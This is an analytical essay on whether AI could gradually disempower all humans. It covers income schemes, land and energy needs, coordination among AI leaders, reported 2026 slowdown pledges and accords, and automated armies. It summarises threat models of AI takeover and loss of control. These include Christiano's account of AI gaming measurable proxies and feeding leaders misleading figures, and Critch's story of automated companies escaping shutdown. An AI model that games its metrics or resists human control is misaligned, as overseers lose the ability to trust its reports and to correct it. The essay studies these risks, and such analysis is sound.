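- **A public wealth fund.** In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI. If such a fund owned a tenth of all American capital, and capital received all of today's output, it would earn about $8,800 a year for each person, before reinvesting anything.
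- **A basic income.** In January 2026 Britain's investment minister, Jason Stockwood, raised the idea of some form of basic income for workers whose industries disappear. Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost about 14 per cent of today's output, but only 0.14 per cent after a hundredfold rise.

At today's output, only the basic income would be enough to support an American with no other money. If output grew a hundredfold, the token tax at the same rate would provide ample support, and the wealth fund would make everyone rich. The children's accounts would help much less, even with that growth, because most people alive today are too old to have one.

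All four proposals are national, so they would not help someone in Bangladesh unless her own government had something to tax. Even a willing government could find it difficult to tax capital. If one of two equally attractive countries raises its tax, owners can put all their new investment in the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that at a 5 per cent return, the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after around a decade. At a 100 per cent return, which they think full automation might make possible, this would take a year or less. Countries would therefore have to agree on a tax. But Trammell and Patel expect taxation to become easier to justify within a democracy, because there would be no hard work left for high taxes to discourage.

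To avoid relying on yearly payments, Davidson suggests that the government tax AI and give everyone a sum of money that they must invest, spending only the returns. Trammell and Patel also think that governments might have to limit how much people spend, because people who used up their capital could never earn it back. Under Davidson's plan, the government would no longer have to vote for people's income every year, but it would still have to leave their accounts alone, which the German savers' government did not do.

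Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes an optimistic scenario in which society resembles a much richer and more unequal Norway. Everyone lives well on the income from AI, but people without much capital have no chance of affecting the wider world. In this scenario, the income premise is false, but relative disempowerment still happens.

### Pricing owners out of food

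A person with a good income could still starve if the price of food rose faster. Suppose that her income covers her basic needs *C* times over, and that it grows *g* percentage points a year more slowly than the price of those needs. With continuous growth, her income will just cover them after

*t* = ln(*C*) / (*g* / 100) years.

| Income as a multiple of basic needs | 5 points behind | 1 point behind | Keeping pace |
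|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 years | 230 years | Never |
| 100 | 92 years | 460 years | Never |
| 1,000 | 138 years | 690 years | Never |

By the World Bank's poverty line of $3 a day, someone with an income of about $110,000 a year can cover basic needs 100 times over. If her income grew 5 percentage points a year more slowly than the cost of those needs, starting out ten times richer would give her only another 46 years. Whether she runs out of food depends much more on how far her income growth lags than on how rich she is at the start.

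Dilution could turn a relative loss into an absolute one. If the price of land rises as fast as the economy grows, and human wealth grows more slowly, people can buy less land every year even though they keep getting richer. An owner whose share of the economy shrinks by 5 per cent a year can buy about 5 per cent less land each year.

But people who own a scarce resource gain when its price rises, and a family with its own field doesn't have to buy land at any price. Duvenaud answers that governments already tax land, partly to move older people out of houses larger than they need. Suppose a field worth $10,000 feeds a family, and its price rises ten-thousandfold. A 1 per cent property tax would then be $1 million a year, although the field would grow no more food than before. The family could sell it for $100 million and live on the money, but would then be exposed to rising food prices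 like everyone else.

For a long time, necessities would probably become cheaper. Robots could farm, build houses and lay pipes, and better solar panels could lower the price of energy. Trammell and Patel see few signs that natural resources are taking a larger share of income, and Montana pasture still costs only about $920 an acre. Duvenaud expects the early period to look very good for the average person, with luxury apartments and cheap services.

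He expects the danger to come later, after the economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce again. Trammell and Patel similarly suppose that resources would take nearly all income once solar panels and robot factories filled the world. Prices would rise sooner if machines competed for fertile land, pollution ruined harvests or firms stopped making fertiliser, and later if machines moved into deserts, the oceans or space.

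### How much land and energy people need

Kulveit and colleagues partly base their warning about extinction on the claim that human flourishing needs "substantial resources in global terms". Human survival alone requires a substantial share of the world's land, at least with today's farming, but not of its energy.

An average person eats about 2,500 kilocalories a day, which is about 120 watts. For eight billion people that is about 1 terawatt, compared with the roughly 20 terawatts the world uses. Growing, transporting and cooking food takes more energy than the food contains, and the UN estimates that the food system uses about 30 per cent of the world's energy. Much of that is used for processing, refrigeration and cooking, which people could cut back in an emergency.

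Farming takes up about 45 per cent of the world's habitable land. About four-fifths of that farmland is used for livestock and their feed, yet it supplies less than a fifth of the world's calories. If everyone ate only plants, farming would need about a quarter as much land, or roughly a tenth of the habitable total.

Machines would not need much of the remaining land until their economy was very large. A square metre in a sunny place receives about 200 watts of sunlight on average over a year, and a good solar panel turns about 40 of those watts into electricity. To supply 100 times the energy the world uses now, panels would have to cover about 50 million square kilometres, as much land as farming uses today. Energy use would take a little over 90 years to reach that level if it grew by 5 per cent a year, and more than 200 years at 2 per cent.

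Once that happened, crops would compete badly for land. A hectare of good English wheat yields about eight tonnes, enough calories for about 30 people for a year, and sells for perhaps £1,400. Solar panels on the same hectare would generate about 480 megawatt-hours, worth more than £20,000 before costs. Landowners don't cover every wheat field with panels because cheaper land is available elsewhere and people will buy only so much power, but a machine economy might buy far more.

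New ways of making food could greatly reduce the conflict. Dorian Leger and colleagues estimated in 2021 that bacteria grown using solar power could produce about ten times as much protein per hectare as soya beans. How much land humanity needs therefore depends on its technology, and a civilisation that could replace all human workers could presumably also grow food in tanks. Someone would still have to build the tanks, and people would need money to buy the food.

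### Would a little altruism be enough?

Supporting everyone alive at $3 a day each would cost about 5 per cent of the world's output. If output grew a thousandfold and necessities cost no more than they do now, the share would fall to 0.005 per cent, or one part in 20,000. The owners of the machines would need to care only very slightly about other people to give up that much. But if the price of necessities rose as fast as output, the share would stay at 5 per cent, and the owners would need much more goodwill.

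Wiblin put a similar argument about land to Duvenaud. He asked why machines would fight people over the Earth, which is tiny compared with everything in space and intercepts only about half a billionth of the Sun's light. Machines could leave half of its surface to people and lose almost nothing.

Duvenaud replied that an owner's altruism might favour someone else. He imagined 10 or 100 people living comfortably on an acre. Others might come to see this as "criminally decadent", because the same resources could support perhaps millions of digital minds that seemed more sympathetic or morally superior.

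His figure of millions assumes that each digital mind would use less than a hundredth of the power a human brain uses. Solar panels covering a sunny acre would supply about 160 kilowatts. A brain uses about 20 watts, so the acre could run about 8,000 digital minds at that power. But the argument works almost as well with 8,000, since that is still far more than 100.

The argument from small altruism also requires owners who care at least a little about existing humans in particular. Duvenaud is right that a general concern for welfare might not be enough. An owner who wanted as many happy minds as possible would have a reason to replace the 100 people on the acre, however much room there was in space, because every additional acre would add more minds. Many people think instead that killing someone is much worse than failing to create someone, and an owner who held this view would leave the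 100 people alone.

He also doubted that anyone could make a binding promise to leave the Earth to people. He compared people to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. A unified government that valued the monkeys could protect the forest. Without such a government, the monkeys would eventually have a neighbour who wanted the last piece of their land, even though there was plenty of room elsewhere.

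The decline of Borneo's orangutans suggests that even a government's protection may not be enough. Indonesia and Malaysia protect them by law, and people around the world give money to save them. Yet researchers estimate that Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015, as companies cleared forest for timber and palm oil and people hunted the animals. Tens of thousands remain, mostly where nobody has yet found a more profitable use for the forest or where someone enforces the law. Unlike orangutans, people could negotiate the terms of their own protection, and they would have the most bargaining power before machines took over their work.

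## Rulers and company heads: could every human lose power for good?

A president or the head of an AI company would not have to bargain for protection, because the machines would take orders from her. People in her position have the most power and the best means of keeping it. The universality premise is that even they would lose it, and the permanence premise is that nobody would ever get it back.

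### Davidson's objection

Tom Davidson expects power to become concentrated if citizens lose their economic leverage. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he describes how this could happen without anyone planning a coup. The capital owners, executives and officials at the top could let competition weaken everyone below them.

He sees little reason to expect the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies to lose power too, as long as AI does what its owners want. Each could ask a truthful and extremely capable AI adviser whether current plans would end in disaster. This fits his guess that every human losing power with alignment solved is only a tenth as likely as power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

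He gives no calculation for this ratio, but a simple example shows why it might be low. Suppose that 30 people run the leading states and companies, and that each has only a 10 per cent chance of keeping control, whatever happens to the others. The chance that all 30 lose it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. A defender of the universality premise therefore needs a cause that would make all of them lose control together, such as a flaw in an AI model they all use or a race that none of them can leave.

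Davidson thinks rulers and company heads could leave a race. He compares the race to a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do badly if both cheat. Players who expect to meet again can punish cheating, so cooperation can last.

In an invented example, two companies earn 3 each a year if both develop AI slowly, and 1 each if both race. A company that races alone earns 5 for one year, after which both race. If each company values next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's, developing slowly for ever is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 to each. Racing alone first is worth 5 + 0.9 × 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 14, so neither company races.

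If cheating also brings a probability *q* of a permanent lead worth 5 a year, it is worth 14 + 36*q*, which is more than 30 once *q* exceeds about 44 per cent. AI could well be like this, since a company that automated its own research first might never lose its lead. But the race would then have a winner, and if the winner's machines obeyed its owners, the outcome would still be power concentration.

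### How leaders might lose control anyway

A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that leaders might knowingly trade away their long-term control. A leader could choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which "my AI will take over my domain and do as it pleases". Each deal would pressure other leaders to make one, because a leader who loses the competition today has nothing to protect later.

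Davidson asked why the leader would not use an AI that represented his interests. The co-author answered that safer AI might perform much worse, so competition would stop people from using it even if they knew how to build it. Suppose a company under close human control grows by 20 per cent a year, and a rival that gives up control grows by 25 per cent. If they start at the same size, the careful company will have 31 per cent of their combined size after 20 years and about 11 per cent after 50.

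But by then the careful company would be about 9,000 times its original size, so its owners would lose everything only if the rival attacked them or took essential resources. A government could also forbid companies to give up control, as long as it did not fear falling behind other countries.

The same co-author added that leaders who all want an agreement may still fail to agree on how to divide its benefits, because no division is obviously correct. A country that is ahead in AI will want to slow down in a way that keeps its lead, while a country that is behind will want to catch up first. Davidson describes another obstacle. To confirm that a rival's AI will keep an agreement, a country may need its own AI to inspect the rival's training data and code. The rival will probably refuse, because the inspecting AI could pass on the rival's secrets.

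Jan Kulveit questioned whether a few dozen people control these institutions. He thinks the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it. For example, if the head of a company refuses to sell a profitable product, the board can replace her. But control then passes to the board, which consists of people. For every human to lose power, directors, shareholders and regulators would all have to become figureheads too, with AI systems deciding what the institution does.

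Good advice might not prevent this, because a truthful AI would help only the leaders who wanted the truth. Another participant in the discussion asked why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad advisers when better ones are available.

Two earlier accounts describe causes that could affect all leaders together. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning is better at achieving goals people can measure than the ones they really care about. A police AI might reduce reported crime without reducing crime, and an investment AI might increase an owner's wealth on paper without increasing her real control over anything. Human decisions would gradually have less effect. Christiano thought some states might slow down but would then fall behind economically and militarily.

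A president who relied on the same misleading figures as everyone else could lose control without noticing. The universality premise requires a common cause of this kind, but this one depends on AI that does not do what people really want. Davidson compares his story, in which AI diverts most of the value it produces, to Christiano's.

Andrew Critch put more weight on competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story, companies automate their management, and the most automated ones outpace the rest and trade mostly with one another. People eventually realise that these companies' goals conflict with human survival, but by then people depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. Industry then ruins farmland, drinking water and the air. Critch emphasised that stopping one company would change little, because another would take over its role.

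Critch's story applies to the companies' owners too, because they need air like everyone else. It is also the hardest version to believe, because every government with the power to stop the companies would have to wait until it was too late, even though it could see what was coming.

In both stories, the machines pursue the wrong goals, and people's loss of work makes this more dangerous. A participant in the discussion of Davidson's post pointed out that even seriously misaligned AI might do limited harm if it still needed people. A co-author agreed, saying that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. One exception was the Khmer Rouge, which caused the deaths of roughly a fifth of Cambodia's population between 1975 and 1979, even though it relied on Cambodians to grow its rice.

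### Kings who lost their power

Kulveit's example of a figurehead is the British monarch. Officials collect taxes in his name, but he neither sets nor spends them. A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power through a slow, unnoticed process. Charles I fought Parliament, and his opponents beheaded him in 1649. James II fled in 1688 after William of Orange invaded. A Macmillan history textbook attributes the loss of both thrones to political revolutions. According to CHNM's *Monarchy Falls*, an online history of the French Revolution, revolutionaries deposed Louis XVI in August 1792 and executed him the next year.

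The commenter thought later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they knew what had happened to kings who refused. On this reading, the parallel with AI would be machines seizing some countries by force and others then surrendering. That is a conventional AI takeover, and the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* was meant not to depend on one.

Each side is right about part of the history. Violence ended the claims of Charles and James to rule without Parliament. But the monarchy kept losing power for well over a century after 1688, and no British king lost his throne to a revolution in that time. Queen Anne was the last monarch to veto a bill, in 1708, and William IV was the last to dismiss a government, in 1834. Neither could have known that no successor would do it again. This supports Kulveit's claim that a ruler can keep an office while gradually losing its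 power.

The history of kings does not support the universality premise, because other people took the power that kings lost. They could take it because kings needed them. Charles I recalled Parliament in 1640 because he could not otherwise pay for a war against the Scots. James II had a large army, but some of his senior officers deserted to William of Orange. A king whose machines earned his income and fought his wars would have needed neither Parliament nor the officers. This history therefore suggests that automation would strengthen a ruler, as long as the machines obeyed him.

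The commenter also described a gentler way for rulers to lose power. The French court read Voltaire, who was hostile to it, because nobody on its own side was as witty. Some aristocrats came to believe such writers and gave up privileges they could have kept. AI systems that wrote most of what leaders read might likewise persuade them to hand over power. But the commenter doubted this would happen, because wit would no longer be scarce. Even if groups in favour of human control paid for only 1 per cent of what AI produced, their share might be about as engaging as the rest.

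Japan's emperors offer some evidence about whether rulers who lose power lose it for good. They lost most of their power to military rulers in the late twelfth century but kept the throne over the almost 700 years that followed. In 1868, rebels overthrew the last of those military rulers in the emperor's name, but afterwards did most of the governing themselves. The emperor's title helped to bring down the regime only because thousands of armed men were willing to fight for it.

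### Attempts to slow down in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) partly tests Davidson's belief that leaders could coordinate. The 1,171 employees of leading AI companies who signed this statement in July warned that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and political tools to slow everyone down together.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a plan to slow AI development. It has three steps, which he restates in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments would work with the industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Sam Altman,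 the head of OpenAI, was among those who agreed (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that it named no common auditor or single testing method. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI.

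In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the access companies were giving evaluators but thought it was less than the full access the companies had promised.

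On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this a very substantial delay in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI could surpass humans.

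Outsiders could not check the delay. The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company released new models in November. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blogger believes the company did postpone something.

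The White House set dates for parts of the accord only after a meeting on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* says the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal team by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They would also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by that date. In early December, it was too early to know whether all six companies would do what their leaders had signed up to.

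These events are some evidence that leaders can see a common danger and will sometimes make sacrifices to reduce it, but very weak evidence that they would keep a demanding agreement for decades. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the two countries would probably have to coordinate. Dario Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

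Promises about AI will be more credible once rivals can check them. Arms control shows how much depends on inspection. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections, and it secretly built a huge programme to make them. Its 1987 treaty with the United States on medium-range missiles let each side inspect the other's bases, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

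The 2026 promises also concerned dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and the loss of control over a model. Preventing gradual disempowerment might require companies to give up profits from replacing workers and to leave important decisions to people, but the accord did not ask any company to do either.

### Police and soldiers that cannot refuse

The permanence premise is most plausible for ordinary citizens. Until now, even the most brutal rulers have needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people could refuse. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

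Insiders have removed more dictators than popular uprisings have. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them and popular uprisings 32. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that automated police could stop unrest early. But automated armies might protect a ruler even more, because he would have no generals to fear.

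Suppose a massacre requires 20 army units, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If a single AI system controls all the weapons and has the same 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that the massacre goes ahead is 90 per cent. Human refusal does not always prevent a massacre, though. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the Chinese government found other commanders who would.

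Engineers could design armed robots to refuse illegal commands, or to act only if a court and several officials agreed, and such robots might follow these limits more reliably than frightened conscripts would. But a ruler who controlled the software could remove the limits. They would protect people best if other institutions had the power to inspect the software and block changes to it before the ruler had an automated army.

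Even a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would grow old. His heirs might quarrel, a foreign army might invade, or he might decide to share power. A tyranny would have to survive all of these to last for ever. AI could help by enforcing a dead ruler's instructions, which no human guard has ever done for long. This makes a very long tyranny more plausible than it used to be, but does not show that one would never end.

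If no human was in command, AI that seeks power would resist people's attempts to take control back. Davidson finds it hard to see why people could never regain control from AI that does not seek power. One possible reason is that they would depend on it. A country that had relied on machines for three generations might have nobody who could run its farms or power stations. Its people could switch the machines off, but many would starve before they learned to do the work. Training some people in these skills, and keeping tools they could use, would make this kind of loss of control easier to reverse.

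### Is there time to respond?

Davidson also argues that a slow process leaves time to respond. By the time people notice an AI takeover or a coup, it may be too late to resist. With gradual disempowerment, they would have years to see what was going wrong and could use AI to help correct it. If everyone were losing power, everyone would have a strong reason to act. He therefore suggests leaving most work on this danger until later.

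He adds that the partly misaligned AI these scenarios require might not stay partly misaligned. Companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If those systems were good enough to make progress, they could build better ones, which would make faster progress. He acknowledges that this might fail if the problem became harder as AI grew more capable.

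Having time to respond to a threat does not guarantee that governments will. They agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous climate change, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. They were much more successful in protecting the ozone layer, where a few companies made most of the harmful chemicals and could develop substitutes. AI also has few producers, but a country that gave it up might lose a war, whereas customers could switch refrigerants at little cost.

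Davidson's reply is strongest for the scenario in which every human loses power, because the people who could stop the process would then also want to stop it. If power instead became concentrated in a few people, executives and officials would gain from each step, while those who wanted to reverse the process would become less and less able to do so. A slow process therefore protects much better against all humans losing power than against most of them losing it.

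### If a few people keep control

If power became concentrated in a small group with automated armies, that group could still imprison, starve or kill almost everyone else. Mao Zedong's policies caused a famine that killed tens of millions of Chinese people between 1959 and 1961, even though his government depended on peasants for food and taxes. A ruler who depended on nobody would have even less to lose by repeating Mao's mistakes.

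Extinction would require more than this. The rulers would presumably keep themselves and their families alive, and probably others whose company or admiration they wanted. They could still die in a war fought with engineered diseases, or choose to have no human successors, but everyone else losing their work would not make either outcome inevitable.

The outcome also wouldn't fit the loss-of-control route, since some humans would remain in control. But it could be an existential catastrophe under Toby Ord's definition, which includes an unrecoverable dystopia. The tyranny would have to last, because a civilisation that overthrew its rulers after a century could still have a good future, even if billions of people had died by then.
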